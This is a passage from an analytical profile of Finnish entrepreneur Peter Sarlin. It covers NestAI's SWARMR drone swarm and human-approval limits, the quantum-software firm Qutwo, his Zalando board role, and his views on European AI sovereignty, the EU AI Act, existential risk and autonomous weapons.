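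NestAI had more than 150 engineers and scientists in May 2026 and close to 200 in July. By late August it had 230 employees in Finland, according to Söderlund. Sarlin told the Swedish business site Breakit that the company was already profitable in 2025 and that he expected revenue to grow from €3.3 million that year to about €30 million in 2026. That would be roughly €130,000 per employee, about twice Silo AI's figure for 2023. Söderlund also cites an estimate by the newspaper Dagens Industri that NestAI is worth more than 5 billion Swedish kronor. That is two-thirds of the price he gives for Silo AI, although NestAI's revenue in its last full year was a fraction of Silo AI's.

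### The SWARMR drone swarm

The most concrete product so far is SWARMR, a group of drones that Patria and NestAI showed on 2 December 2026. Singsit's *Patria demonstrates AI-enabled SWARMR drone system in Finland* (2026) reports that the event was closed and held at a training area in Finland. Nexithon Technologies' *Patria's SWARMR Is a Software Bet, Not an Airframe* (2026), a commentary based on Patria's announcements, gives the fullest description.

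The swarm has two kinds of drone. Scouts carry cameras and target-recognition software and relay data to the ground. Strikers carry explosives or other weapons. All the drones run NestOS and share data over a mesh network, in which each one can pass on messages for the others.

1. The operator plans the mission at a ground station, chooses how many drones of each type to use, and sends each drone its part of the plan.
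2. The drones fly and coordinate by themselves. If an enemy jams satellite navigation, they work out their position from what their cameras see.
3. Scouts recognise possible targets automatically and pass the data to the Strikers and the operator.
4. The operator approves or refuses each attack.
5. Scouts inspect the damage afterwards.

The software finds the target, and a human decides whether to strike it. This limits the machine's independence, but the value of that limit depends on how much the operator can check. If an operator needs 20 seconds to look at the images and decide, the swarm can make only three attacks a minute, however many Strikers are in the air. Nexithon Technologies likewise warns that a single operator's approvals could limit how fast the whole swarm attacks. In combat, operators would be under strong pressure to approve faster, and an operator who accepts nearly everything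 the software proposes adds little protection against its mistakes.

Keeping a human in control is harder when the radio link to the ground fails. Patria says that the swarm keeps coordinating in that case. If an operator must approve every attack as it happens, a swarm that is cut off can keep flying and watching but cannot attack. If approving the mission plan in advance counts as approval, the swarm could attack without anyone having seen the target, which makes the promise of a human decision much weaker.

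The event showed that Patria and NestAI had a system to demonstrate about six months after announcing their partnership. Flight under jamming, coordination without a ground link and accurate target recognition remain company claims until someone publishes test results. A single demonstration could not test the claim that SWARMR will keep improving after delivery. Nexithon Technologies considers this the most important promise, but doubts that European armies, which are used to certifying a fixed design, can approve changes to weapons software quickly enough to benefit from it.

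The price and number of drones are also unknown. Both matter because a swarm is useful in war only if an army can afford to lose drones. Patria hopes to solve this with General Cherry, a Ukrainian drone maker. The two plan to develop drones together and produce them in Finland, according to *Patria to join with Ukraine's General Cherry to make drones in Finland* (Ruitenberg, 2026). By the time of the demonstration, Patria had not published a production schedule or unit cost for the venture.

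### Qutwo

Sarlin founded Qutwo with Kaj-Mikael Björk, who had also co-founded Silo AI, and Kuan Yen Tan of IQM. The company announced its plans in February 2026. A quantum computer uses the behaviour of very small physical systems to do certain calculations in far fewer steps than an ordinary computer needs. Today's machines are too small and too prone to error for most business use. Qutwo sells Qutwo OS, software meant to let companies prepare before better machines arrive, but does not build quantum computers itself.

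Qutwo OS sends each of a company's computing tasks to the most suitable kind of machine. For now it chooses mainly between ordinary computing and "quantum-inspired" computing, in which ordinary chips run methods borrowed from the mathematics of quantum physics. Real quantum hardware becomes a third option once it is good enough. According to The Quantum Insider's *After $655 Million Exit, Silo AI Founder Leads Quantum Startup Launch* (2026), the software also simulates how a task could move from one kind of machine to another, because most companies do not know which of their calculations would benefit. Sarlin told TechCrunch that Qutwo was not betting on a date for useful quantum computers.

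One customer is OP Pohjola, a Finnish financial group, which is working with Qutwo on risk analysis, fraud detection and the choice of investments. These tasks suit different machines. Ordinary machine learning is good at fraud detection, which mostly means recognising patterns in past payments. Choosing investments means searching through combinations, and if a bank can either buy or leave each of just 50 assets, there are more than a quadrillion possible portfolios. Quantum-inspired methods search for a good one without trying them all. A quantum computer might one day do this better, but nobody has yet shown that it would for a bank's real portfolio at a reasonable cost.

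In May 2026 Qutwo raised €25 million from wealthy individuals at a valuation of €325 million. Besides Junestrand, the investors included Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. According to Tech.eu's *Peter Sarlin's AI startup Qutwo hits €325M valuation months after launch*, the company had more than 50 staff and had secured over €20 million of contracted revenue since its launch. However, The Next Web's *Peter Sarlin’s Qutwo hits $380m valuation in an angel round* (2026) cites an earlier report that Qutwo already had contracts worth €20 million at launch. If both figures are right, Qutwo sold little in its first three months. Contracted revenue is money that customers have agreed to pay, possibly over several years, so it cannot be compared directly with annual sales.

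The Next Web attributes the price mainly to Sarlin's record and raises three doubts. If useful quantum hardware comes late, Qutwo will remain a seller of ordinary and quantum-inspired software, a less valuable business than the one investors paid for. Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer access to quantum computers through their cloud services and already have the customers. Qutwo is also trying to do in months what took Silo AI years.

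The first doubt is the most serious, although it would not necessarily cause the company to fail. Much of Qutwo's current client work seems close to Silo AI's old business of building AI for large companies, which can grow without a quantum computer. But consulting income did not explain the price AMD paid for Silo AI, and it may not support Qutwo's valuation either.

### Zalando and other posts

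Qutwo's other well-known customer is Zalando, which wants to turn its shopping assistant into an AI agent that takes account of a customer's tastes and plans. When Zalando (2026) nominated Sarlin for its supervisory board on 30 March, it said it was already working with Qutwo on this. A German supervisory board appoints and oversees the managers who run the company, so Sarlin would oversee a client of his own firm.

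Zalando's shareholders elected him on 12 May 2026 (Zalando, 2026). He received 92.99% of the votes cast (Zalando, *Voting results Annual General Meeting 2026*, 2026), and only the motion on the executive pay report had less support that day. His term ends at the 2027 annual meeting.

Zalando's *Kompetenzprofil Aufsichtsrat* (2026) classes Sarlin as an independent member, but classes Anders Povlsen, the head of the Danish clothing group Bestseller, as not independent because of a relevant business relationship. Zalando presumably considers its dealings with Qutwo too small to affect Sarlin's judgement. The sums may well be small for Zalando, but a customer of its size matters a great deal to a company as young as Qutwo.

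Sarlin also chairs PostScriptum and Foundation PS. Åbo Akademi has chosen him as its alumnus of the year for 2027.

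## His views on European control of AI, regulation and AI risk

Sarlin has given his opinions mostly in interviews and press releases, usually while speaking for one of his companies. He has talked often about European control of AI, less about regulation, and very little about whether advanced AI could endanger humanity.

### Three meanings of sovereignty

AI sovereignty is the ability of a country or region to build, run and control the AI it depends on. People who accept that definition still disagree about what it requires. Some think a European company has to own the model. Others care about where the engineers work and where the computers are located. Others want users to be able to run the model on their own machines and change it without the maker's permission. A model can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others. For example, a Finnish hospital could run an American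 company's open model on its own computers, while a European company could sell access to a model that its customers can't inspect or move.

When Silo AI was building its SiloGen unit, Sarlin mostly took European control of AI to mean control by its users. In January 2024 he told Rumberg, in *Peter Sarlin from Silo AI on building a European AI flagship*, that he wanted an open model that European companies could build on, so that the value would be created in Europe. He kept this position after the sale to AMD. In CBN's *CEO Peter Sarlin on Silo AI's US$665m acquisition by AMD*, an interview from the November 2024 issue of the Cypriot magazine GOLD, he said the company had built its open models "to strengthen European digital sovereignty". Early in 2025 he also cited the company's location, telling The Innovator that Silo AI still had its headquarters in Finland.

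Sarlin emphasised ownership more at NestAI. When the company announced a partnership with the Finnish munitions maker FORCIT, he said "Europe must own the foundations of its own security", according to the trade news site Nordic Defence Sector. In the May 2026 announcement with Patria, he focused on location, saying defence AI should be built "in Europe, by Europeans". He returned to user control when NestAI signed its letter of intent with Finland and Estonia. TNW's *Finland’s NestAI is building the AI layer Europe’s militaries want to own* (2026) reports that he wanted the development of military capabilities to stay "in the hands of the nations who operate the systems".

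These statements could be consistent if user control is enough for commercial software but weapons need a European owner, though Sarlin doesn't seem to have drawn that line explicitly. His emphasis has also followed his business interests. At AMD he stressed what an American owner could offer, and now that he sells European-owned defence software, he stresses European ownership. But he has a good independent reason for the change. *Peter Sarlin’s NestAI wants to help Europe reduce reliance on foreign models* (Nugent, 2026) reports that the US government ordered a suspension of exports of the best models from Anthropic, an American AI company, weeks before NestAI released its first models in July 2026. Sarlin said this showed why Europe had to own and control the models behind its military capabilities.

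The table applies the three meanings to his two families of models.

| Meaning | Poro and Viking after the sale | NestAI's defence models |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | AMD, an American company | NestAI, whose main known investors are Finnish |
| Location | Team based in Finland, training on LUMI | Team mainly in Finland, training on LUMI, with more computing capacity from AMD |
| User control | Anyone can download, run and change them | Armies can combine equipment from several makers, but it is unclear whether they can retrain the models without NestAI |

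Poro is open in the sense that its parameters are public, while NestOS is open only in the sense that it works with other manufacturers' equipment. An army using NestOS is therefore protected from depending on one hardware supplier, but it may still depend on NestAI.

Both families also rely on American chips. A US export order would not stop the AMD processors already in Finland from working, but it could prevent Finland from buying more. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the Estonian think tank ICDS, sets a more demanding standard by calling for European allies to be able to use AI, including advanced models, in defence without the US. It also calls for them to build "an entire European AI ecosystem", of which NestAI would supply only part.

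### Who earns the money from AI

Sarlin made his economic case for European AI most fully in a 2024 op-ed for the Finnish business newspaper Kauppalehti, which Silo AI published in a longer English version. He argued that AI creates value only as a feature of a product people use, such as a search engine or a car's driving aids. Each use produces data that improves the feature, and the better product attracts more users. The company that owns the product therefore keeps much of the gain, and its home country benefits. If Europeans merely became skilled users of ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, they would work more efficiently, but most of the profit would go elsewhere. He had given investors similar advice that January, telling Rumberg that he would be "careful about investing in pureplay AI companies".

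The companies that sell models have since done far better than this advice implied. Fortune reported that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, about twelve times what it was a year earlier (*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). In *AI wasn't overhyped*, Benjamin Todd (2026) put the combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at $100 billion by July.

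Sarlin has a partial defence, because revenue is not the same as the value a company keeps. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in that quarter and mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts, so much of the money went to its suppliers. Sarlin could also point out that model developers sell their own products. His op-ed lists ChatGPT among the AI-powered products that Europe should learn to make rather than just use.

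But that defence weakens the conclusion he drew for Europe. If developing a leading model is one way to get a leading product, Europe can't treat models as a component to buy. A software company that rents its model may also be paying a future competitor. The op-ed is still persuasive about the advantage of owning the customer relationship, but much less so about the modest role it gives model developers. Its argument also suited Silo AI, whose clients were mostly companies that wanted AI in their own products.

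### What Europe lacks

Sarlin thinks Europe lacks "scalable digital products" and the technology companies that build them. In early 2025 he told The Innovator that European competitiveness depended on turning research into large businesses, not on regulatory frameworks or "standalone AI development". His main remedy was a true single market, because a start-up in Finland or Cyprus soon runs into national boundaries. He signed the EU Inc petition, a campaign by European founders to make it easier for a company to operate across the whole EU. He worried less about money, telling GOLD that capital markets are global and that a good enough project will find private funding. He thought Europe needed more "moonshots", projects ambitious enough to attract the best people.

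Europe 2031, a scenario by technology-policy writers and investors, puts models and computing power first. One of its contributors wrote in Semafor in July 2026 that only one European company, Mistral of France, was anywhere near the frontier. Europe also had only a fraction of the 25 gigawatts of AI computing capacity in the US, measured by the electrical power data centres can draw. The group warned that Europe could become an economic backwater unless it changed course.

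The two sides disagree about computing. Sarlin listed "significant compute infrastructure" among Europe's strengths, citing LUMI and a planned €600 million AI computing centre in Finland. LUMI was large enough to train Poro, but developing a frontier model and serving it to hundreds of millions of people takes far more computing power. That matters only if European companies can't always rent a good model. If several suppliers compete to sell them one, product companies are scarcer than good models and Sarlin is right. But if a foreign government can cut off the best models, as happened in 2026, products built on them are fragile however good they are.

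In defence, Sarlin now accepts the second view, up to a point. "There is no general artificial intelligence that always works in all environments," he told Ruotuväki, the magazine of the Finnish Defence Forces. He told Nugent that NestAI would specialise rather than compete with the general-purpose models of Anthropic and OpenAI, because a battlefield changes more than any road. A self-driving car has to recognise a street in summer and in winter, but an enemy sets out to break things, and a map made before a bombardment may be useless after it. The models therefore need continual retraining on local data. Nordic Defence Sector reports that NestAI trains them on data from NestOS and on simulated scenarios set along Europe's eastern flank, including some too rare or dangerous to rehearse.

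This argument is strong for drones, which also need models small enough to run on cheap hardware. (NestAI is working on that problem with Qutwo, another of Sarlin's companies.) It is weaker for command software, which combines reports and plans missions, because those tasks are much closer to what general models already do. Helsing, a larger defence-AI company in Munich, has instead formed an alliance with Mistral, according to TNW. Silo AI's own history is a warning, since newer general-purpose models overtook Viking within about two years.

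### Language models as infrastructure

Shortly before the sale, Sarlin told TNW that multilingual language models were part of "Europe's digital infrastructure". The phrase likens them to roads or power grids, which many businesses need but few could build alone. He argued that open models trained on Europe's languages would let local companies build products and keep the profits in the region. He also wanted such models to reflect European values and culture.

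Lutz Finger, the host of Cornell Keynotes, doubts that language is much of an obstacle. He said large language models are multilingual by definition, in the sense that they turn text into an internal numerical form. At one start-up he works with, it makes no difference to the model whether customers speak Italian, German or English. But all three languages have plenty of training text. For Finnish, Sarlin's case was stronger than Finger's in 2024, when Poro wrote the language far better than English-centred models of similar size. It has weakened since then, because general models have improved and the Finnish "infrastructure" now builds on an American model, Meta's Llama, which was the starting point for Poro 2.

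Openness also does little to keep profits in Europe, because an American company can download Viking as easily as a Swedish one. It does guarantee continued access, because AMD can stop developing the models but can't take back the copies people already have. That makes the models useful as insurance, though less so each year that nobody updates them.

### The dispute over the sale to AMD

Jennifer Schenker, who interviewed Sarlin for The Innovator, told him that her first reaction to the deal had been dismay that another European company had gone to the Americans. The objection is stronger in his case than in most because he had described Silo AI's mission as building "Europe's flagship AI company" and then sold it. He says that Europe most lacks technology companies that grow large, and Silo AI was one of the more promising candidates to become one.

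He replied that the sale was a deliberate choice. Silo AI did not have to sell and was not looking for a buyer, but he thought it could "create even more value as part of AMD". It had never aimed for "hyper growth". The team would stay in Finland, continue to help European clients and gain global ones, and AMD had committed to expanding the work.

Sarlin argued that the best researchers go where the hardest problems are, which now often means an American company. In his view, if that company employs them in Europe, they remain part of the local economy and some later start businesses there. He cited Paris, where he said people from US-owned companies had gone on to form Mistral and H Company.

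Events have partly supported him. NestAI has hired people from Silo AI, and Sarlin and Kaj-Mikael Björk later founded Qutwo. Some of the proceeds have gone into European start-ups and Finnish professorships. But the founders' choices don't reliably predict what other employees will do, and there seem to be no public figures on how many have stayed or started companies. The two halves of his argument also conflict, because every engineer who moves to NestAI leaves the team that was supposed to stay.

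His reply also doesn't fully answer the complaint about flagships. If Silo AI was never meant to grow very fast, it was an unlikely flagship. But in the same interview he said it had raised money in 2022 to become a product business, which is the kind of company he thinks Europe needs. His statement that it did not have to sell also supports the critics, since it means the company could have stayed independent. He can fairly say that a consultancy with about €20 million in revenue had little chance of matching the largest model developers alone, and that the sale paid for further attempts. Whether Europe gained overall depends mainly on how those attempts turn out.

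### Regulation and the EU AI Act

Sarlin told Rumberg that AI needs rules, as other technologies do, but that they should apply to particular industries and uses. "AI" covers a set of different techniques, and he thought lawmakers would struggle to define it well enough to regulate it as one thing. He therefore approved of the parts of the EU's AI Act that sort systems by use, but was uneasy about the late addition of duties for developers of foundation models, the large general models that others adapt. Silo AI was developing such models at the time.

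His op-ed that year put more emphasis on the drawbacks of regulation. He wrote that rules should make AI safe, but that governments should compare the benefit with the harm to innovation, because in practice they would mostly be "regulating companies with software products". By early 2025 he was asking for "clear implementation of existing laws" and simpler rules for growing companies. He gave no estimate of compliance costs, so it is hard to say how much regulation he would remove.

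Regulating by use is difficult mainly because a flaw in a general model can end up in thousands of products. The model's developer can test for the flaw once and correct it, but a hospital or bank that rents the model often can't do either. Sarlin's own example of a serious AI risk is also too general for any single industry's regulator to deal with. He said that people can no longer tell whether they are dealing with a human or a machine, and that this would produce a flood of information of uncertain accuracy and purpose, which "needs to be regulated".

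The Act does address it across all sectors. Its duties to disclose AI interactions and label deepfakes began to apply in August 2026, according to a timetable from Teknologiateollisuus (2026), the Finnish technology industry's association. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, and until August 2028 for AI in products that safety law already covers. The delay gives software companies more time, but it also prolongs the uncertainty that Sarlin had hoped the Act would end. The delay matters little to NestAI's defence work, because the Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

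### Existential risk

Sarlin told Rumberg in January 2024 that existential risk from AI, the risk that it could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future, was not "a relevant discussion given the current state of technology", though he added that nobody knew what later technology would be like. When CBN raised the possibility that November that advanced AI might develop goals that conflict with human ones, known as the alignment problem, he again thought the worry premature. He said language models learn to predict the next token and do nothing else, so they would not become "superhuman robots that take over the world".

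The weak step in this argument is inferring what a model can do from how it learns. Working out a good move or a valid step helps a model predict the next line of a chess game or a proof. Sarlin himself told Rumberg that models develop broader capabilities as they learn to predict. His description is also dated, because developers now train models further by rewarding them for completing tasks, so next-token prediction is only part of how they learn. Developers also use models as agents that plan and act over many steps.

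Michael Nielsen gives a more fundamental reply in *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025), a talk on why experts disagree about artificial superintelligence. He argues that superintelligence would be dangerous even if it always obeyed, because it would give great power to whoever used it and make dangerous technologies easier to create. In his view, many people find a rogue AI implausible and wrongly conclude that there is no existential risk. Sarlin's answer to CBN followed this pattern. He said, "These robots will serve us," but they could also serve someone trying to make a biological weapon.

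Calling the discussion premature also assumes that there will be time to hold it later. The Semafor article recalls that some physicists a century ago dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" while others warned, correctly, that it could lead to a terrible weapon. Under Sarlin's own alarm rule for financial crises, if missing a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a warning is justified at any probability above 1%. He does not appear to have applied the rule to AI, and doing so reliably would be hard, because his models learned their probabilities from past crises and there are no past cases of human extinction. But the rule does show that an unlikely danger can deserve attention now.

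In *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence*, written for a Swedish magazine, Haggstrom (2026) wants AI development curbed as soon as possible. The Semafor author takes AI risk seriously but still wants Europe to build its own safe AI industry.

The GOLD interview appears to be Sarlin's last published comment on existential risk, and AI has changed a great deal in the two years since. His 2026 remark that no general AI works in every environment was about military models, not superintelligence. He may have said more in Finnish or Swedish, but the available record doesn't show whether he still considers the question premature. A commercial interest in AI doesn't determine what someone will say about its dangers, since the heads of some leading AI companies both sell the technology and warn about it.

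### Autonomous weapons

Sarlin has said even less about autonomous weapons. He came closest to stating a general principle in December 2025, when he told Business Finland that AI in critical environments must be "robust, transparent and reliable at all times". He does not seem to have said publicly whether a machine should ever choose a human target by itself.

His companies have said slightly more. NestAI and FORCIT plan to connect munitions and sensors, which until now worked separately, into a network that can react faster. Both companies said its autonomous actions would remain under human control "to meet current regulations", in the words of Nordic Defence Sector. NestAI also says its first drone models will let unmanned systems make independent decisions, and they are meant to work even when communications fail. The two statements are compatible if the independent decisions concern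 navigation and a person still decides whether to attack, but the companies have not said this explicitly.

The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) describes the work of Davidovic, a researcher who thinks such assurances are too vague to govern anything. A useful policy has to specify why humans should be involved, what kind of involvement it requires and what it covers. The FORCIT announcement gives one reason, compliance with the law, but doesn't specify the kind of involvement. As with SWARMR, a person might approve each attack or only the plan. An army could even describe just being able to call off a strike as human control.

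Competition may also weaken whichever rule an army chooses. Paul Scharre warns on the 80,000 Hours podcast that if one side lets machines decide faster, the other has to follow, even if the decisions are worse. He compares this to stock markets, where trading programs act in milliseconds and have caused sudden crashes before anyone could step in. A "flash war" could escalate in the same way. Sarlin has talked about a different kind of speed. He told Nugent that NestAI aims to match the pace at which Ukrainian forces adapt their technology. An army can update its software every week and still have a person approve each attack, but requiring that approval is harder when a product's selling point is a faster reaction, as it is with the FORCIT network.
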